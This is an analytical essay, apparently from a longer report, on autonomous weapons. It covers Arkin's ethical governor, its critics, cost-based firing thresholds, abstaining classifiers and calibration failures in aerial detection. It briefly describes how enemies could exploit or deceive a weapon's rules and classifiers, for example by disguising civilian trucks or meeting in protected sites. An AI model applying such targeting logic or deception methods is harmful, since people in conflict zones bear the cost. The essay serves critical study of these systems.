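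Captors can also test a surrender by giving orders. In Mosul in 2017, Iraqi forces told Islamic State fighters to come forward in small groups. The fighters refused, and according to Jasutis and colleagues, they had been planning a mass suicide attack. An autonomous weapon could order people to put down their rifles and walk apart. This would expose many tricks, but a soldier with shattered legs would fail the test because he couldn't walk.

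### When silence counts against people

Surrender beacons could also endanger people without one. Sparrow explains that autonomous weapons would still need to recognise raised hands unless armies agreed that only a beacon counted as surrender. Under that agreement, soldiers who had a broken beacon or had been separated from theirs could not surrender to an autonomous weapon. He thinks it is debatable whether this would be acceptable, since no system can guarantee that every surrender succeeds.

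The danger grows when commanders rely on the signal against a force with few beacons. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 soldiers in a regular army want to surrender and that 90 of them have working beacons. Of the 910 who send no signal, only 10 (about 1%) want to surrender, so silence is fairly good evidence that a soldier is still fighting. In a militia of the same size where only 10 of the 100 have beacons, 90 of the 990 silent fighters (about 9%) want to surrender, almost the same as the 10% of the whole militia. A commander who learned to trust silence against the army would greatly underestimate how many of the militia's silent fighters want to surrender.

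As with a spoken challenge, designers could avoid this by giving no weight to a missing signal. The weapon would still have to look for raised hands, white flags, handwritten signs and bodies that don't move. Beacons would then help the soldiers who carry them without making anyone else less safe, but designers would also have the harder task of recognising people without beacons.

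## Arkin's ethical governor and the argument over coded restraint

A weapon that gives no weight to missing signals still needs rules for deciding when to fire. Between 2007 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such rules with US Army funding and called them an ethical governor, after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor is software that checks each attack proposed by the weapon's control program before the hardware can carry it out. It allows an attack only if an order requires it and no rule forbids it. The crew of the Vincennes did the reverse in 1988, firing because nothing had proved the aircraft harmless.

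### From a proposed attack to a decision

The governor checks each proposed attack in this order:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need.
2. The perception software gives the target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor withholds fire. The weapon could then manoeuvre to get a better look.
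3. The governor checks a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
5. The governor looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one it holds fire, even if the attack would be lawful.
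6. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would cause an acceptable amount of harm. If it finds none, it holds fire.

Arkin's ethical governor permits an attack only if the certainty of the target's identification reaches a set threshold, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. When identification is inconclusive, the default is therefore to hold fire and keep watching. This protects people whose identification is uncertain, but not people the software misclassifies with enough certainty to reach the threshold.

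Operators can switch individual rules on or off for a mission. Changing the rules that encode the laws of war requires two-key permission, but the threshold is a mission setting.

### A funeral in the kill zone

In one of Arkin's published scenarios, a simulated drone patrols a route with two "kill zones" where it is allowed to attack. In the first zone, it finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery.

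The drone's control software, which Arkin's team had set to attack every enemy it identified, proposes an attack. The governor converts the sensor data and mission information into statements that the target is identified, is inside the kill zone, is a gathering of soldiers, and is close to a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark. It then retrieves the active prohibitions, one of which forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. The governor blocks the attack without considering obligations or weapons and reports which rule it applied. The drone resumes its patrol.

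This rule protects the mourners only because they are in a cemetery. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field inside the kill zone, the prohibition would not have applied. If the cemetery had been missing from the drone's data, the governor would presumably have had no reason to block the strike.

The prohibitions therefore resemble the exemptions that Article 36 criticises, because they protect only what the weapon detects or its designers have listed. The governor is safer than a weapon that relies on exemptions alone because it also requires positive identification, so a missing exemption endangers only people the software has already taken for enemies, and those near them.

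In a second scenario, the governor gets as far as choosing a weapon. The drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi, and an order to engage enemy convoys obliges it to attack. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, which Arkin's team had assigned a 90% chance of success and a 2,000-foot radius for civilian casualties. It rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartments, and chooses one that might kill the people in the taxi.

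A Hellfire missile had a civilian casualty radius of only 20 feet, but a 20% chance of success. The governor never compares the Hellfire with the stronger weapon, because it evaluates a weaker weapon only if it can't find an acceptable release point for the stronger one. It had identified the taxi correctly and still permitted an attack that endangered its occupants. The law allows some incidental harm to civilians, so even a governor that worked perfectly would sometimes approve attacks that kill them.

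### What Arkin's team built

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, lists three working prototypes: the governor; an adviser that tells operators about their responsibility before a mission; and a module that changes the robot's behaviour according to a simulated level of guilt. The team demonstrated them in its own simulation software. The demonstrations show that the rules produce the intended decision when the inputs are correct, but not that a sensor could supply correct inputs.

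Arkin calls his work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusions of his 117-page technical report, which are reproduced in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). He also admits that nobody can tell whether ethical military robots will ever exist, according to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of his 2009 book.

The names of the components make the software sound more capable than it is. Arkin's report to the Army describes an artificial "conscience", a set of limits on what the robot may do. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and one of Arkin's main critics, warns in a 2012 article for the International Review of the Red Cross that describing robots in human terms obscures the legal issues. "Governor" is a better name because it also refers to a device that limits an engine, which doesn't require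 understanding.

### Why a machine might wait longer than a soldier

The governor could hold fire in doubt whatever its owner's motives. Arkin's reason for expecting it to do better than soldiers is that a machine has less to lose. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers who are unsure about a stranger may shoot because waiting could get them killed.
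2. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, and a commander can sacrifice it.
3. A robot can therefore wait, accept damage and hold fire until the target's identity is clear.
4. Better sensors, more sources of data and the absence of fear and anger will help it use that time well.
5. Robots could therefore harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, even if they sometimes make mistakes.

Arkin makes the same argument in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, writing that "first-do-no-harm" should replace "shoot first, ask questions later". He adds that if robots did outperform soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them.

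Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq as evidence of how soldiers behave. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they deserved dignity and respect.

These figures are disturbing, but they mostly concern hostility toward civilians, not mistakes about who is a civilian. Investigators usually found that soldiers who shot harmless people at Iraqi checkpoints had followed the rules. The claim about self-preservation fits those shootings better than the survey does, since a gunner with one second to judge a car has a strong reason not to wait.

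Arkin also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the bias that may have led sailors on the Vincennes to hear reports that a climbing airliner was descending. A robot need not have this bias, but software makes other mistakes that stress doesn't cause, as when the Patriot's software classified a Tornado jet as a missile.

### The operator who is already safe

Sharkey (2012) points out in a chapter on automated warfare that fear diminishes with distance from the enemy. A person controlling a drone from another continent is in no physical danger, so a remotely operated robot can wait and accept damage just as an autonomous one can, while a human still interprets what its camera shows. The argument from self-preservation is a good reason to send a machine instead of a soldier, but not to let the machine decide.

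Arkin's defense of autonomy also depends on software using the extra time better than a remote operator would. He points out that drone crews far from the fighting have killed civilians by mistake. That is a fair point against relying on human operators, but it also shows that being out of danger isn't enough to produce restraint. The possibility of a cut or jammed link is a better argument for autonomy, because the operator then can't decide anything, though designers could still make the weapon hold fire until the link returns.

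Soldiers are also sometimes more reluctant to kill than the comparison assumes. Both Arkin and Sharkey cite S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15–20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Historians have disputed Marshall's figures, but if the figures are even partly right, eliminating emotion would remove a source of restraint as well as panic.

### What the robot is worth to its commander

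A commander may want to avoid losing a robot even though the robot has no interest in its own survival. In *Out of the Loop*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two scholars at the US Naval War College, argue that commanders may take this into account. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and in their view what is feasible depends partly on the survivability of the weapon system. In their example, a commander need not send a second, unmanned aircraft to help identify targets if the risk to the aircraft outweighs the improvement in identification.

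How much is lost by waiting depends on what is behind the robot. Suppose that 100 people approach and five are attackers, each of whom will destroy one robot that waits to be fired on. If the robots wait, five are destroyed. If they instead fire on the 20 people who look most suspicious, four of whom are attackers, only one robot is lost but 16 harmless people are killed. The commander has killed four innocent people for each of the four robots saved, which is very hard to defend.

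Suppose the robot guards a camp, and each attacker who gets past it will kill ten soldiers. Fifty soldiers would die if the robot waited, compared with ten soldiers and the 16 harmless people if it fired early. The presumption of civilian status would still protect these people, four in five of whom are harmless. But the commander, unlike the robot, is now under the same pressure as the gunner at the checkpoint.

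The argument from self-preservation therefore works best for cheap machines that operate alone, and much less well for an expensive aircraft, a scarce missile battery or a sentry in front of a barracks. Armies also buy robots for other reasons. In slides from about 2014, Arkin listed the military's motives as needing fewer soldiers, covering more ground, striking further and losing fewer troops, and noted that reducing ethical violations was not yet among them.

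### Restraint that an enemy can predict

An enemy who learned that the governor never permits attacks near a cemetery could hold meetings in one. Human soldiers face the same problem, because they too must obey public laws that protect hospitals and places of worship. But a human commander can notice that the same supposed mourners have come every day for a week. The governor would need a rule for that, and every drone running the same software would have the same gap until someone fixed it.

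A weapon that waits for the enemy to fire first has a similar weakness. Attackers could walk up to it unarmed and disable it by hand, or send people past it to study how it responds. If it is cheap and alone, its owner can tolerate the loss. But commanders who lost many robots this way would probably lower the threshold for firing, and a robot might then shoot a villager who approached it.

Sharkey's newsletter article (2019, in *Robots at war*) raises the possibility that an enemy could trick a robot into wrongful killing, as well as exploiting its restraint. Someone who knew the target profile could make a civilian truck resemble a military one, and the governor might then approve an attack on it. The governor's prohibitions could all work as designed and still not prevent the attack, because the governor would be applying them to false information.

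### Doubt as an adjustable setting

Schmitt and Thurnher think designers could, in principle, program a weapon to measure doubt about whether a target is a combatant. Software would assign values to what the sensors detect. A target small enough to be a child would lower the estimated probability that the target is a combatant, while a weapon or gunfire would raise it. The system would not attack if doubt reached a set level, and commanders could not lawfully use the system where that level would be unreasonable.

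Their standard is whether a reasonable attacker with the same information would hesitate. They would let commanders adjust the threshold before launch, for example to allow more doubt where enemy forces have been very active. Later systems might let commanders change it remotely during an operation, for example after reports that displaced civilians have arrived. More advanced systems might adjust the threshold themselves, allowing more doubt when a vehicle is moving toward friendly forces than when it is moving away.

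Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that measuring doubt precisely would be "highly challenging" and that machines are unlikely to make the law's subjective judgements for the foreseeable future. People would have to make many of those judgements in advance. They also adopt Arkin's idea that a robot could hold fire until someone shot at it, or sacrifice itself to reveal a combatant.

The proposal is useful because it forces commanders to state how much doubt they accept, and investigators could later check the setting. It also makes restraint easy to remove, because the same software could require more certainty or less. Arkin sees the robot's expendability as a reason to demand more, while Schmitt and Thurnher would let commanders demand less when troops are at risk.

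The rule about approaching vehicles is the most worrying part. In Iraq, most of the people killed in cars that came too close to American soldiers were civilians. People fleeing a battle may also drive toward the side they hope will protect them. Driving toward friendly troops is a reason to act sooner if the driver is an attacker, but it is weak evidence that the driver is one. A system that lowered its threshold for every approaching car would treat the need to act quickly as evidence that the driver is hostile.

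### What the governor takes for granted

Arkin's team assumed that software could accurately distinguish targets and measure its own uncertainty, and called this a major assumption of their research. Arkin's 2010 article still lists the recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems remaining", and the later article on noncombatants describes recognising people who are out of the fight as a similarly daunting, unsolved problem. The governor has a step for a target who has surrendered, but the perception software must first recognise the surrender.

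The Tornado shootdown shows how much depends on this assumption. If the Patriot had reported to the governor, with high certainty, that the aircraft was an incoming missile, the governor's rules would not have forbidden the attack and would probably have required it. They could have prevented it only if the certainty had been low or a rule had required a second source.

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), Sharkey argues that autonomous weapons can't distinguish combatants from noncombatants or ensure that civilian harm stays proportionate to military advantage. Of the first task, he told Scientific American that he could "see no way that autonomous robots can deliver this for us". His doubts about proportionality apply to the governor's last step. Its table allows low collateral damage for a target of priority two and medium damage for priority three, but Arkin's team invented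 those values for the demonstration.

### Can anyone specify what a civilian looks like?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied artificial intelligence for decades, thinks better sensors would not solve the problem. In a briefing for UN talks, Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argues as follows:

1. Military rules don't specify every situation in which they apply. They rely on soldiers to understand the situation around them, which the military calls situational awareness.
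2. A machine needs its designers to state unambiguously which conditions should trigger which actions.
3. Nobody has a definition of a civilian that software could use. Additional Protocol I essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants.
4. Enemies work hard to defeat any assumptions about how they will behave.
5. Designers therefore can't encode the judgement that lawful killing requires.

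Arkin accepts some of this. In a survey of the field that UNODA (2017) published, he writes that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their terms mean different things in different contexts, and that they often conflict. He regards these as difficulties for research, whereas Suchman thinks the problem is probably unsolvable.

The governor avoids part of the third step because it only has to recognise combatants and can leave everyone else alone, without defining a civilian. That could work against tanks or warships, but it is much harder in a village where fighters wear ordinary clothes, and there Suchman's objection is persuasive.

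Her second step is less convincing now. Software can now learn to classify images without a written definition, and it has become much better at describing unfamiliar scenes since she wrote that there was no evidence of progress. But enemies who study the software can still change their behaviour, and a description of what people are doing may not reveal why.

Suchman also argues persuasively that testing whether a program follows its specification is different from testing whether the specification fits the situation. Arkin's simulations did the first, but the second would require repeated trials in conditions close to real combat, which designers can't safely run with a lethal weapon.

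The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello raised a related objection in a 2012 book chapter on robotic warfare. They argue that in a town where fighters and civilians mix, a soldier often has to work out what people believe, feel and intend. In their view, people do this partly by drawing on their own emotions, which a robot without emotions can't do. Bello did not oppose coded ethics in general, and had helped write a 2006 paper, which Arkin's team cited, on using logic to build ethically correct robots.

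Guarini and Bello's argument challenges Arkin's view that a lack of emotion is an advantage. Fear may make a soldier shoot too early, but knowing what fear is like may help the soldier understand why someone is running. Still, software that feels no fear might learn that frightened people run, just as a doctor can recognise a pain they have never had. Guarini and Bello identify an ability the weapon must have, but they don't show that it requires emotion.

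### Why a low score is not the same as doubt

Schmitt and Thurnher treat doubt as a number that the weapon calculates about its target. Devitt's (2020) philosophical study of what such weapons can know, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, helps show what this leaves out. On a traditional account, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian if the soldier believes it, it is true, and the belief is justified. The table shows how some of these conditions can be met without the others.

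| State | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | The soldier correctly identifies a civilian, for good reasons | Seeing the shepherd's sheep and the wolf he is shooting at |
| False belief | The soldier takes a fighter for a civilian | A fighter hides a weapon and travels with a child |
| Disbelief | The evidence identifies a civilian, but the soldier doesn't accept it | Suspecting that the Shejaiya hostages' calls for help were a trap |
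| Unjustified belief | The soldier is right by luck | Assuming that anyone Médecins Sans Frontières treats is a civilian, though it also treats fighters |

Devitt wants weapons to represent their attitude to their own beliefs, including confidence, scepticism and ignorance, and to act differently in each state. A low score means the sensor data give little support for calling the target a combatant, but doubt also includes asking whether the process that produced the score is working.

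A high score can therefore be doubtful. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If an attack cuts its communications, only the camera remains. The drone's score might still be 97%, but Devitt thinks it may no longer have enough justification and may have to withdraw. Arkin's governor would stop only if losing the other sources lowered the certainty it received, or if someone had written a rule for that situation.

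In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank sees civilians in front of a target on a data feed that is usually reliable. An enemy has faked the feed, but real civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief seems justified but is true only by luck. Devitt applies a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick and concludes that the soldier doesn't know civilians are there, because the soldier would have believed it even if there were none.

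The missing IFF reply aboard the Gettysburg fails the same test, because the ship's faulty equipment might have shown no reply from a friendly jet either. A weapon could run a version of this test by regularly querying a known friendly aircraft. If it detects no reply from that aircraft, it should not rely on its equipment.

Devitt proposes that a weapon act on probabilities for low-risk tasks such as navigation but require knowledge before it attacks. This division is sensible, but it depends on designers foreseeing how the weapon's evidence might fail, because a weapon can't react to a fake feed it can't detect.

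Devitt is also too optimistic about the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. She considers its automatic mode safe because it checks a target's speed, whether it is approaching and whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and she thinks only offensive weapons could meet those criteria. The Patriot's criteria were also supposed to pick out missiles, but friendly aircraft met them twice in 2003.

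### The governor after 2009

Arkin's survey for UNODA shows that researchers kept the idea of a separate layer that checks a robot's actions, but mostly applied it outside combat. His group adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that intervenes when the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and their carer deteriorates. The robot uses rules from occupational therapy manuals. Researchers in Bristol gave two small robots a layer that predicts the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. Another British group checked the ethical choices of civilian drones using formal verification, which proves mathematically that software follows its specification.

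The closest military successor comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Its researchers give undersea vehicles ethical constraints, check mission plans against them in advance, and monitor for violations during the mission. They tested this on search missions in which the vehicle had to avoid forbidden areas. By 2022 they had organised the design like a ship's crew, with separate levels for commanding the mission, directing tasks and operating the controls.

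A forbidden area is much easier to define in code than a civilian, because someone can draw the area on a map and the vehicle can check its position against it. None of the projects in Arkin's survey tackled the problem of recognising who is a combatant, which he had assumed away in designing his governor. In 2017, Arkin thought battlefield use of ethical autonomy was probably a decade or two away.

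By 2013 Arkin had also narrowed his proposal to wars between states and tightly limited situations, excluding the conflicts of the time, which were typically counterinsurgencies. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and wrote that he was not averse to an outright ban. His position is therefore closer to his critics' than the debate often suggests, though Sharkey and Suchman want a prohibition and Arkin wants the research to continue.

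Some critics argue that research on ethical governors is itself wrong because it makes autonomous weapons seem legitimate. Elke Schwarz discusses the challenges of algorithmic ethics for these weapons in "Engineering Moral Failure?", a chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

Nardacci's 2026 proposal for recognising surrender brings back one of the governor's better features, a pause before attacking in unclear cases. The proposal passes those cases to a human, whereas Arkin's drone could keep watching by itself. Like Arkin's governor, the proposal still depends on software to detect unclear cases.

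## Classifiers that may answer "don't know"

Arkin's governor holds fire when the perception software reports too little certainty about a target. That software is a classifier, a program that sorts images or signals into categories. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that such programs normally make a prediction for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied classifiers that can abstain, assigning no category when their confidence is too low.

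### Why an ordinary classifier always picks a category

Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. For each new image, the classifier calculates one number per category, and a final step typically converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. The classifier then outputs the category with the highest score.

Because the scores must add up to 1, some category always gets the highest score. Suppose a classifier has been trained only to tell military trucks from ambulances, and an unmarked farm truck carrying casualties drives past. A score of 0.95 for "military truck" means that the picture looks much more like the military trucks in the training data than like the ambulances, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is either one.

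*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons can deliver their promised precision only if software has first "objectified and categorized" potential targets.

A classifier that can abstain doesn't have to assign the farm truck to a known category. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies between known categories, like a figure at dusk who could be a soldier with a rifle or a villager with a pipe. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data. A method that detects ambiguity can easily miss novelty, because an unfamiliar object may strongly resemble one known category.

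### Chow's rule and the cost of a mistake

C. K. Chow proposed the standard rule for ambiguity in 1957 and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and every abstention carries a smaller penalty, c. If the most likely category has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should choose it only when 1 − p is less than c.

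*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories in which the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.2 and the penalty for a mistake is 1. The classifier picks a category when its probability exceeds 0.8 and otherwise abstains. With a lower c, it abstains more often and makes fewer mistakes.

This version of the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but killing a civilian is much worse than letting one soldier pass. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold for unequal costs. Applied to a decision about force, the derivation runs as follows:

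1. Let p be the probability that a person is a lawful target. A wrongful engagement costs W, a missed engagement costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing.
2. Attacking costs (1 − p) × W on average.
3. Holding fire costs p × M on average.
4. Attacking is therefore cheaper only when (1 − p) × W < p × M, which means p > W / (W + M).

If a wrongful engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 0.99. At 9 to 1 it is 0.9, and if the two mistakes are equally bad it is 0.5. Elkan notes that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and by the same logic a force that accepts the 99-to-1 ratio should spare someone who is 95% likely to be a fighter.

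With only these two actions, "civilian" and "don't know" have the same result, since the weapon holds fire either way. Abstention matters when it leads to something else, such as a second look or a question to a human. Suppose that killing a civilian counts as a loss of 99, missing a fighter as 1, and asking a human as 0.5, and that the human is always right. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then to hold fire when the probability that the person is a fighter is below 0.5, ask between 0.5 and about 0.995, and attack only above that. The option to ask raises the threshold for attacking because a 1% risk of killing a civilian is an expected loss of 0.99, while asking is a loss of only 0.5.

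### Why many people reject pricing lives

Lawyers have debated similar calculations for decades. In 1968 John Kaplan used decision theory to analyse how certain a court should be before it convicts. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer would give a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces criticism of such models to Laurence Tribe in 1971. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* includes the objection that judges and jurors should aim at the truth rather than the best expected outcome.

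Weighing errors against each other is harder to defend in war, because the attacker decides how bad each error is and someone else bears the risk. If a commander decides that letting a missile launcher escape would be as bad as killing a civilian family in a similar truck, the confidence required to attack falls to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Many people also think a civilian has a right not to be attacked that no number of dead fighters can outweigh.

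The formula also allows attacks without any evidence about the person attacked. If 995 of the 1,000 people in a valley are fighters, anyone there has a 99.5% chance of being one, which exceeds the threshold before a sensor has detected anything. The weapon could then kill a farmer because nearly everyone else in the valley is a fighter. The legal presumption of civilian status, by contrast, concerns doubt about the particular person.

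Every threshold for shooting implies how bad one error is relative to the other. Soldiers who shoot when they are 90% sure act as though killing a civilian were nine times as bad as missing a fighter, whether or not they would say so. A defender can point to this ratio and add that making it explicit lets others object to it. But the arithmetic doesn't show that people hold such a ratio. Someone might shoot at 95% after seeing the person open fire, yet refuse at 99.5% when the only evidence is the valley's population, and no single ratio produces both choices.

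The formula is more useful for showing that a system is bad than for justifying its use. If a system does badly even by the values its owner assigned to each outcome, people who object to assigning such values at all have no reason to accept it either.

### A score of 0.99 that is wrong 29% of the time

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, "which is impossible in practice", according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). A hypothetical system shows how much this can matter. It scans 10,000 people, 200 of them fighters, and its owner has set the threshold at 0.99.

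| | Score above 0.99 | Score of 0.99 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Civilians | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| Everyone | 169 | 9,831 | 10,000 |

The system would attack 169 people, 49 of whom (29%) are civilians. If its scores were accurate, fewer than two would be civilians. Its owner counts attacking a civilian as 99 times as bad as missing a fighter, so its 49 attacks on civilians and 80 missed fighters give a penalty of 49 × 99 + 80 = 4,931. A weapon that never fired would miss all 200 fighters, for a penalty of 200, which makes the system about 25 times worse than never firing.

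The same system would look excellent by common measures, because it sorts 98.7% of people correctly and spares 99.5% of civilians. Its scores may also have been accurate in testing. If the testers used 5,000 fighters and 5,000 civilians, the same rates would give 3,000 fighters and 25 civilians scores above 0.99, and 99.2% of that group would be fighters. The classifier works equally well in both places, but the field has 49 civilians for every fighter instead of one, which is also why a failed challenge is weak evidence in a town.

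Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the mix of people changes. A score of 0.99 from the half-and-half test means odds of 99 to 1 that someone is a fighter. Dividing by 49 leaves odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. For the true probability to reach 0.99, the original score would have to be about 0.9998, or one mistake in about 4,850 cases. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 cases at that score without a mistake.

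The correction works only if the owner knows what share of the people are fighters, and if the fighters and civilians look the way they did in testing. Nobody knows the share on a forest trail precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. If the true share were 1% instead of 2%, the uncorrected system would select about 60 fighters and 50 civilians, so 45% of the people it attacked would be civilians.

### Calibration, and what clouds did to it

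A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 turn out as predicted. To measure this, testers group predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a classifier useful. A program that gave everyone on the trail a 2% chance of being a fighter would be perfectly calibrated if 2% were fighters, but it couldn't tell the fighters from anyone else. Calibration is also averaged across people, so scores can be accurate for people in general and badly wrong for wheelchair users.

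In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models stay calibrated when image quality drops. They trained a simple final layer for each of 16 models on four sets of satellite and aerial images, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur at five strengths. The models classified scenes and land types, not people.

On clear images, average accuracy was 84%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 15% and the gap ranged from 32 to 82 points across models. Almost all the models were overconfident. Knowing which model had the most reliable confidence scores on clear images was almost no help in predicting which would have the most reliable scores under cloud.

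On clear images, abstaining on the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence made the rest more accurate. As the cloud thickened and calibration failed, this benefit shrank toward zero because the models assigned high confidence to their mistakes.

The standard repairs didn't help much. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant, which engineers choose using clear images. With this repair, models pretrained on satellite and aerial images still had an average gap of 40 points under moderately heavy cloud. Another method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The clouds were artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the whole models, so other training might work better. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar result for medical images, after testing cancer detection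 on data from a different hospital. It describes abstaining classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong" when data differ from their training data.

Few developers check for this problem. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported calibration. Similarly, *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that recent work on a standard dataset for finding people in infrared drone images focuses on accuracy and doesn't evaluate whether the detectors' confidence is reliable.

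### Finding people from the air

The closest public tests involve rescue drones, which have to spot people from above but not identify them. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors on two sets of rescue images. They fixed each detector's confidence threshold using clear images, as a rescue team would before a flight, and then simulated smoke, dust, rain, floodwater, glare and poor light.

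In clear conditions, the detectors found 75–89% of the people. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened the images to the level of a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either set. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because a measure covering every possible threshold also fell almost to zero. In 300 real night photographs, one detector found 2 of 759 people. Those photographs showed city streets, which its training images did not, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

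Retraining on moderately dark images helped somewhat. The detectors then found 6–19% of people in the darkest simulated images, but when Vinaykumar and Kamasani retested one on the real photographs, it found only 4 of the 759 people. Glare also raised one detector's false detections from 33 to 655.

An operator would easily notice hundreds of false alarms but would get no sign of the failures in the dark, because a frame full of undetected people looks the same as an empty one. A weapon that fires only on people it detects would not target anyone it missed, but it could still kill them as bystanders, because a check for civilians near the target would not count them. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring the light during the flight and not relying on a detector as the main search method in conditions where tests have shown it fails. This is a better safeguard than a confidence score,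 because the light reading doesn't depend on the detector.

A threshold set in one place can also produce too many false alarms in another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, set thresholds for a standard detector at one mountain location, intended to give either 0.5 or one false alarm per image. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. In their own drone footage, a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes was among the detectors' 16 best candidates at most 7.5% of the time.

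Venkat and Anjali also found that published tests can make a detector look better than it is. In one widely available version of a rescue dataset, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. In an exploratory comparison on a separate thermal dataset, a detector's success rate was 33% when the training and test images came from the same recordings and 12% when they apparently didn't.

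Devitt warned that a drone's score might stay high after it lost most of its sources of information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) removed two-thirds of the frames from videos before asking Google's Gemini model about them, and the model's confidence changed only modestly. Sometimes a few frames are enough to answer a question, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

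### Recognising something nobody listed

*Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) defines open-set recognition as a task in which the classifier must tell the known categories apart and reject inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of flagging inputs that differ from the training data, including familiar things that look unusual.

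Most methods calculate a familiarity score, from either the classifier's confidence or the distance between the new input and the training examples in the classifier's internal representation. Engineers then choose a cut-off that lets most familiar inputs through. The cut-off controls how often the system rejects familiar inputs like those in testing, but it does not guarantee a limit on how many unfamiliar inputs get through, because that depends on which ones the system encounters.

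*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that unfamiliar inputs close to the training data are hard to detect because they are easy to confuse with known categories, while very different ones are easy to detect. In tests for *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, about 61% of the images in one set of similar but unfamiliar objects also passed, compared with 18% in a set of textures. A shepherd with a rifle and a farm truck on a road used by military trucks are both hard cases.

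Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the whole approach is misconceived:

1. A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its known categories.
2. An unfamiliar object may differ from all of them in features the classifier never had a reason to learn.
3. Its internal representation can then look ordinary, and its score can be high.
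4. Low confidence often means something else, such as a familiar image that fits two categories.
5. Neither distance nor confidence therefore measures whether an input is unfamiliar.

In one demonstration, a distance method for detecting dogs, used with a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 14 larger models, when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

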